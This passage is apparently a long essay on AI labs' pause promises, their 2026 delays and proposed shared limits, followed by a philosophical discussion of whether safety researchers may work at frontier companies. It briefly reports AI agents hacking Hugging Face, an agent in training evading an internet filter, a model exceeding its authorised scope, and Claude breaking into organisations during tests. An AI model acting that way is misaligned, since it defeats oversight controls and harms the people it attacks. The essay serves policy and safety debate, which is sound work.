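Karnofsky favoured these promises even though he wrote in 2023 that, if it were all up to him, the world would pause at once. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if development continued on roughly its current path. His ideal was a global pause, backed by law, on larger models, the most useful chips and important improvements in algorithms, which might have to last for decades, perhaps with small steps forward in between. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

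He feared that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might write rules with so many loopholes that reckless developers raced ahead while cautious ones obeyed. Or a law might ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms unregulated. If the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year, then after a two-year ban a company could jump straight to a model trained with sixteen times as much as before the ban. Without the ban, it would have trained an intermediate model first and had a year to study it. The public might also conclude that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

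Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on training runs larger than current ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views with little confidence. His argument is therefore more a reason to choose a pause carefully than to give up on one.

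He liked conditional promises because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on them. People who thought the risks far-fetched could sign, as could those who cared most about staying ahead of other countries. He hoped this would establish that a pause was right under *some* conditions, which people could tighten later. He also said that company policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

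In a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger argued that a good responsible scaling policy (RSP) states what would have to be true before development could resume, which a bare demand to pause does not. He thought governments could later turn the companies' policies into law. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more guarded. He thought good policies would lower the risk and make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to hinder regulation. But he thought a lasting, global and enforced pause that included hardware would lower the risk further, though he doubted that it was politically practical and didn't want it to be the only option.

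Critics replied that a company would bend its promise once competition made it expensive to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that managers see a 5% chance of ever having to halt, and that a halt would cost $20 billion. The promise then has an expected cost of $1 billion, and it may be worth more than that in recruitment and public trust. When a model crosses the threshold, the cost becomes the full $20 billion, and the company has already received most of the benefit. It will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost even more, or if its leaders care enough about the danger or their honesty to accept the loss.

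Some designers suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its promise to pause if a competitor that had made no such promise was close to overtaking it. A promise with that clause is honest but weak, because in a race the clause will often apply. One critic later said he did not object to commitments described this way. He objected that Anthropic employees had not described theirs to him as depending on what every other company did.

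### What became of the promises

At least once, such a promise has led a company to add safeguards, though not to pause. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had found that the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model posed a major new risk, but it activated the next level of safeguards as a precaution, adding costly, stronger protection against jailbreaks and theft. Because these safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

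In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It later removed that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified the new version of 24 February 2026 mainly by citing a collective action problem. It argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

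The reasoning is plausible, because total risk can rise if a careful company stops and reckless ones don't, as in the earlier example. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and critics correctly predicted that competition would undo the promise. The new condition also permits Anthropic to race in the situation where a promise would matter most. A company that is two months ahead and needs six months to finish its safeguards is under the pressure that the original promise was supposed to withstand, whereas one with a long lead could easily pause without a promise.

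One critic wrote that only statements of intent remained, leaving outsiders to decide whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. He still thought it better to end the experiment openly than to pretend it was working. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, serving as an internal guidebook and a model for the industry. The company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws.

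OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if competitors are less careful. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than its competitors'. These conditions have some value, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

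In 2026 both leading companies delayed valuable work several times, at some loss to themselves, although the earlier record might have led one to expect that no company would stop for anything.

On 7 August, a few weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Reuters also reported that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the critical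 level, and two days later it began a limited release.

OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It gave no end date but said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released models on 17 and 23 November, which suggests that at least some of this work had resumed by then, though it could have trained those models before the pause.

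A few days later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

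In July OpenAI said it had responded to observed failures by turning them into tests for a model that works on long tasks, training the model to remember its instructions for longer, and adding a monitor that can pause a session. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. These fixes are useful, but work on them can only begin after something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

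Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches reported that Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In late July the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations during testing. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

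On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining by at least six weeks. The delay is unusual because no incident caused it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quoted him as saying that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Pretraining is now due to start in January, or later if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

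Much of Anthropic's business carried on. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and two more models in early November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though the rise doesn't prove that they welcomed it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

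Amodei's other commitment was that Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. Alignment and security research is exempt, so safety teams get the new model first. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every thirteen weeks, a 14-day wait takes up 15% of the time between models. A 90-day wait takes up nearly all of it, so each model would hardly contribute to the next. Tech Trenches pointed out that Amodei mentions no log of which jobs used the new model and no one assigned to check that the 14-day wait is followed.

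### Conditions or discretion

A promise to pause works if a company names in advance both a danger and a standard for safeguards, finds that a model has reached that danger, and stops until its safeguards meet the standard. OpenAI's August pause comes closest to this. Its framework already defined a critical level for hacking, and the company tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, which is some evidence that written thresholds are useful. But the attack on Hugging Face came first, and without it the pause might have been much smaller or might not have happened. OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra was safe enough, although outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was.

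The September pause was a response to incidents. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed tests that mattered, which is encouraging, but OpenAI said its decision balanced two considerations, and a company can balance them differently next time. Anthropic's November delay came about because Amodei decided that the existing standard was too low and raised it. The delay was not a response to an incident or, by his account, the result of a model crossing a threshold.

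The delays mostly show companies using discretion, sometimes after an incident and once before any had occurred. Discretion let Amodei act on a danger that nobody had written into a policy, whereas a company that follows only its written thresholds will ignore any danger that nobody foresaw when writing them. But discretion depends on who is in charge and how much delay they can accept. The two companies that stopped were also the two in the lead. Six weeks is less than the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a leading developer would spend on safety. Neither company is yet known to have stopped for a year, or to have let a competitor overtake it because its safeguards weren't ready.

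The record counts against the forecast that no company will ever slow down alone. A researcher who stays at Anthropic or OpenAI because she expects to influence such decisions has better reason to stay than she had a year ago. The events of 2026 give much less support to staying because an employer has promised to stop in time. Anthropic's promise got weaker in February, and Amodei's current version, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", contains no threshold or test. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz noted that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if it could no longer build AI safely.

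A company can also make its promise to pause more believable by preparing early. Some researchers have proposed that a company work out, while it is still developing, how it would move more than half of its computing power and of its capabilities staff to safety. They want it to raise safety's share of its effort above 10% as the danger approaches, because a jump from 2% to 50% would be chaotic. Others doubt that a company can make such a shift, since its staff, contracts and habits would push it to resume. Anthropic's transfer of more than a hundred people is a small trial of the idea.

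### Limits that bind everyone

If competition breaks these promises, the obvious remedy is for all the companies to make the same one. Amodei proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked first for outside evaluators in each company, then for shared standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then for coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because nobody will keep to a limit that competitors can secretly ignore. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said explicitly that "pacing", a term also used in the employees' July letter, doesn't mean halting training.

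Amodei also thought that calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In his view, studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky, however, wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. If Karnofsky is right, the companies that raced through those years used up time that he now says is precious, whereas on Amodei's view they lost little. The two agree that time is valuable now, and Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

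Amodei wants government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also thinks companies should start setting standards voluntarily while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the initial government responses, President Trump refused a slowdown and China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

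In November Amodei proposed a law under which regulators would, among other things, block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, WPXI reported. The proposal is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every company near the frontier and an outside body would enforce it. This fits Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, worries that required tests may have no consequences and that companies could write their risk reports to look good. He also noted that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they have trade secrets to protect.

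OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments, auditors or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards, which he wanted to develop from the companies' existing policies. Yet in the same essay he said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier.

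On 22 November he proposed a way to set the limit. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain values of perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Perplexity is the measure of text prediction that OpenAI published in what Zarkesh saw as an act of good faith. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then

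perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) lists scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Since perplexity can't fall below 1, these scores must be on another scale, most likely the average negative log probability from which perplexity is calculated. If so, and if the figures are per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% with GPT-4 to 45% at a score of 0.8. OpenAI associated that change with large gains in mathematics and hacking, so a small error in setting the limit could matter a great deal.

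Perplexity is useful because it applies to every language model and stays informative after models have mastered the usual tests. Companies can also measure it before a model is finished, so they could stop before they had one that could do harm. But they would have to measure it on the same unseen text and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. If one model predicts a passage as well as another but uses half as many tokens, its average loss per token is twice as high. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and methods that let a model reason for longer can make it more capable without changing its score. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model, which is presumably why he wants other measurements too.

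Sam Altman backed Pachocki's proposal and called for shared ways to evaluate models and challenge the case that they are safe. On 30 November OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to say the same. It did not name a threshold, a date or an enforcer. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that Pachocki had not said what the first limit should be or when it should begin, either.

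The milestone for lifting the limit may be harder to define than the limit. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki reported in September that the company could rely on this less as the models improved. If companies reached the agreed score while their monitoring was still getting worse, they would have to wait until someone found a better method. That could take years, and the shared limit would then become the kind of pause Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable.

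## Whether one may take part in what one thinks should not happen

Without an agreement that binds every developer, a researcher who wants a pause has to work among people who she thinks are doing something they shouldn't. The good she expects to achieve may not make this permissible. A hired killer isn't excused because the client would have found somebody else, but few people would blame a nurse for working in a prison that she thinks should close. A safety researcher at a frontier company has something in common with both, and moral philosophers have developed several ways to judge how closely she resembles each.

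### What you owe when others don't do their part

Non-ideal theory is the study, within ethics and political philosophy, of what to do when others will not do what they should. The name comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) mostly described the principles of a perfectly just society in which nearly everyone complies with them. Rawls thought philosophers should work out this ideal first, because reformers need to know what they are aiming at. He devoted only a few pages to how people should respond to injustice.

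When other people don't do what they should, the best thing for you to do may be very different from what would be best if they did. Suppose two drugs cure a disease when a patient takes both, but either drug alone makes her worse. If one is out of stock, the doctor should give neither, even though giving the other would look more like the ideal treatment. Economists call this the problem of the second best. Similarly, the world might be much safer if every AI developer stopped building frontier models, but more dangerous if only the most careful one stopped. We therefore can't infer what the careful developer should do from what every developer would do in a better world, though this doesn't show that it should continue.

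Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, asked whether people owe only their fair share, more than that, or less when others don't do their part. She argued from cases that no single answer is right. Sandra is rich in a society where many people are very poor and the other rich people give nothing. She could lift many more people out of poverty at little cost to herself, so she should probably give more than her share. Hugh does his fair share by campaigning for reform five hours a week. That may be enough, because reform needs more campaigners rather than more hours from him. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but he may not have to, because nobody will join him and protesting alone will only make him enemies.

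Technical safety research is most like Sandra's giving, because one more useful result can help even if nobody else contributes. Campaigning for a pause is like Hugh's work. Resigning in protest is like Jason's case if nobody else will resign and nobody will listen. Valentini stipulated that Jason's protest would achieve nothing, but a researcher can't assume this about her own resignation. Several people left frontier companies with little public response before Coxon's departure drew an enormous one.

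The philosopher A. John Simmons gave stricter guidance in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) lists the four tests that Simmons, following Rawls, applied to policies for an unjust world. A policy must be morally permissible, politically possible, likely to work, and aimed at worse injustices before lesser ones. Other people's failures mostly affect what is possible and what will work. They don't make a forbidden act permissible, so a researcher who has shown that a pause is politically impossible still has to show that taking part is permissible.

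Simmons also wanted people to judge each step by whether it leads towards a fully just society. A step that makes things worse for now can be right if a better-looking one would prevent that society from being reached. For someone whose ideal is a coordinated pause, this counts against safety work that lowers the danger a little but convinces governments that they needn't act. Hendrix doubted that people can plan so far ahead. He thought they had reason to distrust their own political judgement, and suggested starting with injustices they already know how to reduce. A researcher who took his advice would fix the failures she can find in today's models and be wary of elaborate theories about how her career will help bring about a treaty.

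### Predicting your own failure

A safety researcher usually predicts that other people will fail, but philosophers have argued at length about what to do when you predict your own failure. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) gives the best-known example, adapted from a case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he could do. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable who does an adequate job.

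Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he can perform, while actualists think he ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, both sides can agree that he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether his future laziness should affect what he ought to do now.

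Possibilism can require people to do things that end in disaster. The professor must accept even if somebody would die because he didn't write the review. Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being someone who wouldn't fulfil it. Possibilists soften the objection to their own view by saying that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write it. If he declines, he does the best thing consistent with his laziness, but he is still at fault for being lazy.

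Jackson and Pargetter, who defended actualism, accepted that Procrastinate ought to say no and that he also ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they argued that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write, and the reason for saying no would disappear (quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, 2009). They also distinguished evaluating a set of options from choosing the right set (quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009). An actualist can therefore answer "no" to "Should he accept?" and "yes" to "Should he accept and then write?"

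Both views treat other people's failures in much the same way. A researcher can't choose what rival companies will do, so even a possibilist doesn't count a worldwide halt among the researcher's options. Except where she can influence those companies, she can take their behaviour as given.

A researcher might take a job at a frontier company, planning to leave if it abandons its safety rules. A possibilist would tell her to take the job because she can do useful work and then leave when she should. An actualist would ask whether she will leave once she has a mortgage, shares and friends at the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his life so that he can comfortably afford to leave and to see Anthropic's shares lose value. An actualist would consider such a precaution a better justification for taking the job than an intention to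 leave.

A company that plans to continue until just before its models become dangerous is in Procrastinate's position. Suppose, with invented values, that continuing and stopping in time is worth 10, because the company can use its advanced models for safety research. Stopping today is worth 6, and continuing but failing to stop is worth 0. Under possibilism, the company should continue, since it can stop in time. Under actualism, it should stop today if it would fail to stop later. If its managers can only estimate their chance of stopping in time, continuing is better on average only when that chance is above 60%. Managers who doubt that they would stop in time have good reason to stop earlier, or to give an outsider the power to stop them.

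A company could also use its own weakness as an excuse, saying that it has no duty to promise a pause because it would break the promise under commercial pressure. A possibilist would answer that it has a duty to make the promise and keep it. If it won't, it has a duty to say so honestly, but it would still have failed in its first duty. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited what its competitors would do. That is a prediction about other people, which both views allow. If the real reason was that its own managers would have given way, the excuse is much weaker. An employee who says "the company won't stop" is predicting what her managers will do, but a chief executive who says it is partly describing his own choice.

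Campaigners have a related problem, because the best advice to give someone may differ from what that person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, he ought to turn right, but you shouldn't tell him to. A campaigner can therefore think that a company ought to stop even if no other company does, but ask it only for a conditional promise because that is the most it might agree to. Her request isn't evidence that such a promise is all the company owes.

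### George's job

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams described a closer parallel to joining a frontier company. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist says the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins it, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research much more zealously.

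A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept, because his family would benefit and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was the right answer. He paired George's case with that of Jim, who can save nineteen of twenty prisoners from execution by shooting the other one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim but wrong to find the answer obvious, so he wasn't arguing that people should always refuse to take part in something bad.

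Williams objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, yet the utilitarian asks him to set it aside as soon as somebody else's plans change which choice has the best consequences. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest commitments. In an earlier book, *Morality* (1972), he argued that bad people's bad acts draw better people into acts that would be bad in better circumstances. He compared this effect to Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good. Coxon's account of why Anthropic's staff keep racing describes much the same effect.

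A researcher who thinks the race should stop, but takes a pretraining job so that someone keener won't get it, is in George's position. She would do good mainly by working less well than her rival would have, which is a strange aim for a career and hard to keep up among ambitious colleagues. An alignment researcher's position is somewhat different, because her daily work expresses her conviction that AI is dangerous. She is more like George if the laboratory had hired him to develop antidotes. The antidotes might save civilians, but they might also make an army more willing to use the gas, because its own soldiers would be safer. George's integrity would then depend on whether he could honestly see his work as opposing the weapons.

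Critics sometimes call refusals like George's self-indulgent, because he keeps his conscience clean while others suffer the consequences. The criticism is stronger when those consequences may include human extinction. Williams later answered that someone who refuses to do a terrible thing may be thinking about the act rather than himself. That seems right about motives, but it leaves open how much extra danger a researcher may accept to keep her integrity. Williams offered no rule for this and probably didn't think there was one.

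### Degrees of complicity

Complicity is sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin discuss a case from aid work. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million people fled to camps in neighbouring countries. Many of the killers went with them, took control of camps and diverted food and medicine to their fighters. Aid workers who stayed kept innocent refugees alive but also supplied the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed longer.

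Lepora and Goodin treated complicity as a matter of degree. Roughly, they multiplied how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is (which depends partly on what she knew) and how much she contributes, then added something if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution counts for more if the wrong could not, or might not, have happened without it. They also thought that complicity could be justified all things considered, as staying in the camps might have been.

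If this is about right, good motives remove only the added part. A contributor who hates the wrong but knowingly helps bring it about must still answer for the multiplied part. Because badness is one of the factors multiplied, a tiny contribution to something that may kill everyone could be worse than a central contribution to an ordinary crime.

Three people who all believe that a company is recklessly building superintelligence might compare as follows.

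| | Centrality | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining researcher** | High. Her work makes the models more capable. | High, if she follows the safety debate. | She wants better models, though perhaps not a race. |
| **Alignment researcher at the same company** | Low or moderate. It rises if the company needs her work to train or sell its models. | Usually the highest, because danger is her subject. | She wants safety. She shares the company's aim if she also wants it to lead. |
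| **Outside evaluator** | Usually low. It rises if the company can't release a model without her approval. | Limited by what the company shows her. | Little, unless she depends on the company for money or access. |

The pretraining researcher is the most complicit by most measures. But the alignment researcher's position is harder to defend than it looks, because she usually knows the most about the danger and can't plead ignorance. If she thinks Anthropic must win for the world's sake, she may also share the company's purpose more fully than a pretraining colleague who took the job for the salary.

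An evaluator outside the company can be more central than either of them if a release depends on her report. If she doesn't know whether the model is safe, she can reduce her responsibility by saying so. Outside testers reportedly told OpenAI they didn't know whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway, so their approval was not essential. An evaluator who softened her report to keep her access would have a much weaker justification.

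People can also contribute by lending their reputation. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic might make others trust the company more than they should. He published his criticisms partly to show the limits of his endorsement. This probably helps with careful readers, but most people who learn where he works won't read his essay.

All these grades apply only if the company is doing something wrong. If Amodei is right that a careful company should be building powerful AI, merely helping doesn't make anyone at Anthropic complicit. An alignment researcher who thinks her employer is doing wrong can't make this argument, so she has to justify taking part.

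### Whether "someone else would do it" excuses

Replaceability is the claim that if you decline a job, someone else will do it about as well, so declining changes little. It can be true and still excuse very little. A getaway driver may be able to show that the gang had another driver waiting, so his refusal wouldn't have stopped the robbery, but he still took part in it.

The argument also tends to remove everyone's responsibility. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one person's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet the village still goes hungry. A company of thousands can divide its work just as finely. If each person's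 contribution is too small to matter and each person is replaceable, nobody at the company is responsible for anything it does.

Glover concluded that a small share of a large harm counts as a harm. This deals with contributions that are merely small, but not fully with replaceability, because in George's case the weapons research would go faster if he refused. Someone who cares only about consequences should accept this as a reason for George to take the job, but someone who thinks making such weapons is wrong in itself should not, just as she would not murder a person whom somebody else was about to murder.

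A safety researcher who uses replaceability to discount the harm her job does must also discount the good, which people often forget. In the earlier calculation for a harmful company, an alignment researcher did 0.5 units of good and 0.2 of harm. Suppose that if she declined, the company would hire someone who did the same harm and 0.4 units of good. Taking the job would then add only 0.1 units of good. If she could do 0.2 units of good at a non-profit that would otherwise leave the post empty, she should go there. Whether companies can replace their safety staff is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a famous researcher and a recent graduate.

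### Acting as you would want everyone in your position to act

A researcher who justifies staying by saying she would be replaced treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. But thousands of people are asking themselves whether to stay, and if each stays because leaving on their own would achieve nothing, they all stay. This suggests that a researcher should choose as if she were deciding for everyone in her position.

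Some philosophers, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, defend this as a principle of fairness, on which people shouldn't make exceptions of themselves even when nobody is watching. Others defend it with decision theory, the study of rational choice. If you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, your copy will cooperate if you do and defect if you do. You can therefore expect a better result by cooperating, even though your choice doesn't *cause* your copy's. People in an AI race aren't copies of one another, but their choices may be correlated if they have similar values and face similar arguments.

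Carlsmith didn't think this reasoning means that Anthropic should stop alone, even though it would want every developer to stop. Some current and potential developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its decision as a decision for them. He acknowledged that a decision theory might require following the policy these developers would adopt if they had wiser views, but he found that less natural.

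Carlsmith's reply refutes the claim that if one company holds back, all the others will too, but it doesn't show that the companies whose decisions are correlated should race. Suppose there are five developers and four of them reason alike. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if all five race and 10% if all five stop. If the fifth races alone, it might work more slowly, and the risk might be 30%. The four should then stop, even though the fifth never will. If the fifth is so reckless that the risk would be 50% with it racing alone, the four should keep going. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on how dangerous the remaining developers would be, as well as on their refusal to cooperate.

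The same reasoning may give different answers for researchers in different jobs. If a thousand pretraining researchers reasoned alike and all left, the companies would lose skills that take years to learn, and the race might slow considerably. Because their decisions are correlated, each has a reason to leave that she wouldn't have if she were deciding alone. But if a thousand alignment researchers did the same, the companies might continue at nearly the same speed with fewer people looking for danger. A principle that everyone "in your position" should act alike therefore depends on how broadly you define the position. It looks strongest for people whose work is most necessary to the race.

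Someone who accepts the principle as a matter of fairness doesn't need any correlation, so Carlsmith's reply doesn't apply to her. But she faces the same problem as the doctor with the two drugs. What everyone should do if everyone complies may be harmful when some people don't. If she instead asks what everyone should do *given that some will not comply*, she must again estimate consequences, though for a group rather than for herself alone.

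### A flat prohibition on risking extinction

A simpler view is that nobody may impose a serious risk of extinction on the rest of humanity, whatever the expected benefits. Mowshowitz, who doesn't consider himself a deontologist, called building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", that is, wrong in itself even if the results would be good. Playing Russian roulette with a stranger's head is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire, and even if the player gives a fortune to charity for each pull of the trigger. A frontier company would be doing this to about eight billion people who have not agreed to it. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

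Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks that ideally no single government or group of governments would be either, but he is less sure this is feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence. He doesn't conclude that working for such a company is always wrong, because his intuition is that some safety researchers are right to do so.

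A rule against imposing any risk at all would be impossible to live by, since every new technology might conceivably contribute to a disaster, so a workable rule needs a threshold. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its Alignment and Superalignment teams, proposed in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He would have accepted the first atomic test because physicists had calculated convincingly that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but he would have opposed it on much weaker evidence. He thought a one in a thousand chance of doom, which amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, was probably too high.

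Saunders wanted a large margin because people who favour a project often miscalculate its benefits. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but that ten times might be, after independent review. The careful company in the earlier example, which has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, falls far short of ten. By racing, it adds 14 percentage points of risk (40% of its own 35%) and removes 18 that a rival would have added (40% of the rival's 45%), so the benefit is about 1.3 times the harm. To reach a ratio of ten, the company would have to cut the risk from its own superintelligence to 4.5%.

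The company could answer that its presence lowers every person's risk from 45% to 41%, so everyone has a reason to agree to it. This is a strong reply to the comparison with Russian roulette, where the victim gains nothing. But not everyone has been asked whether they agree, and the company produced the figures itself. Saunders thought that such decisions should be made with the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and that people with no money or power at stake should help make them. Until that happens, a company that says it is reducing everyone's risk is deciding for itself whether its own work is justified.

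The prohibition applies directly to those who decide to build and release dangerous systems. It doesn't forbid reducing a risk that others are imposing, so a safety researcher can accept the prohibition and still study how models deceive people or publish a method for detecting deception. Her position is more difficult if the company can't go ahead without her. If she signs a report saying that a model is safe enough when she believes it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, she is helping to impose that risk. The prohibition would require her to refuse to sign, and perhaps to resign if the company expected her signature.

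Saunders faced this question when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The draft set out levels of danger but didn't say whether the company would release a model at the highest level. He recalled a senior executive asking whether he couldn't imagine ever wanting to release one. Saunders and several others pressed OpenAI to commit not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company made that commitment. He was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the company's safety advisers. He thought that when people at a company see bad decisions go uncorrected and can't hold its leaders to account, the safest default is to leave.

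Applied strictly, his margin would exclude even the alignment researcher in the replaceability example. She did 0.5 units of good and 0.2 of harm, a ratio of 2.5, which is better than the company's 1.3 but well short of ten. She could reply that the margin is meant for people who decide to create a risk, and that requiring rescuers to meet it would prevent many good rescues. I think this defence is fair if her work is mostly rescue, but poor if the company treats her work as part of how it builds the next model.

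### Rotblat and the reason that lapsed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He disliked the idea of building an atomic bomb but feared that Germany would build one, and he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt. He no longer had a reason to take part, and he left in December.

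Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled that many were curious to see whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

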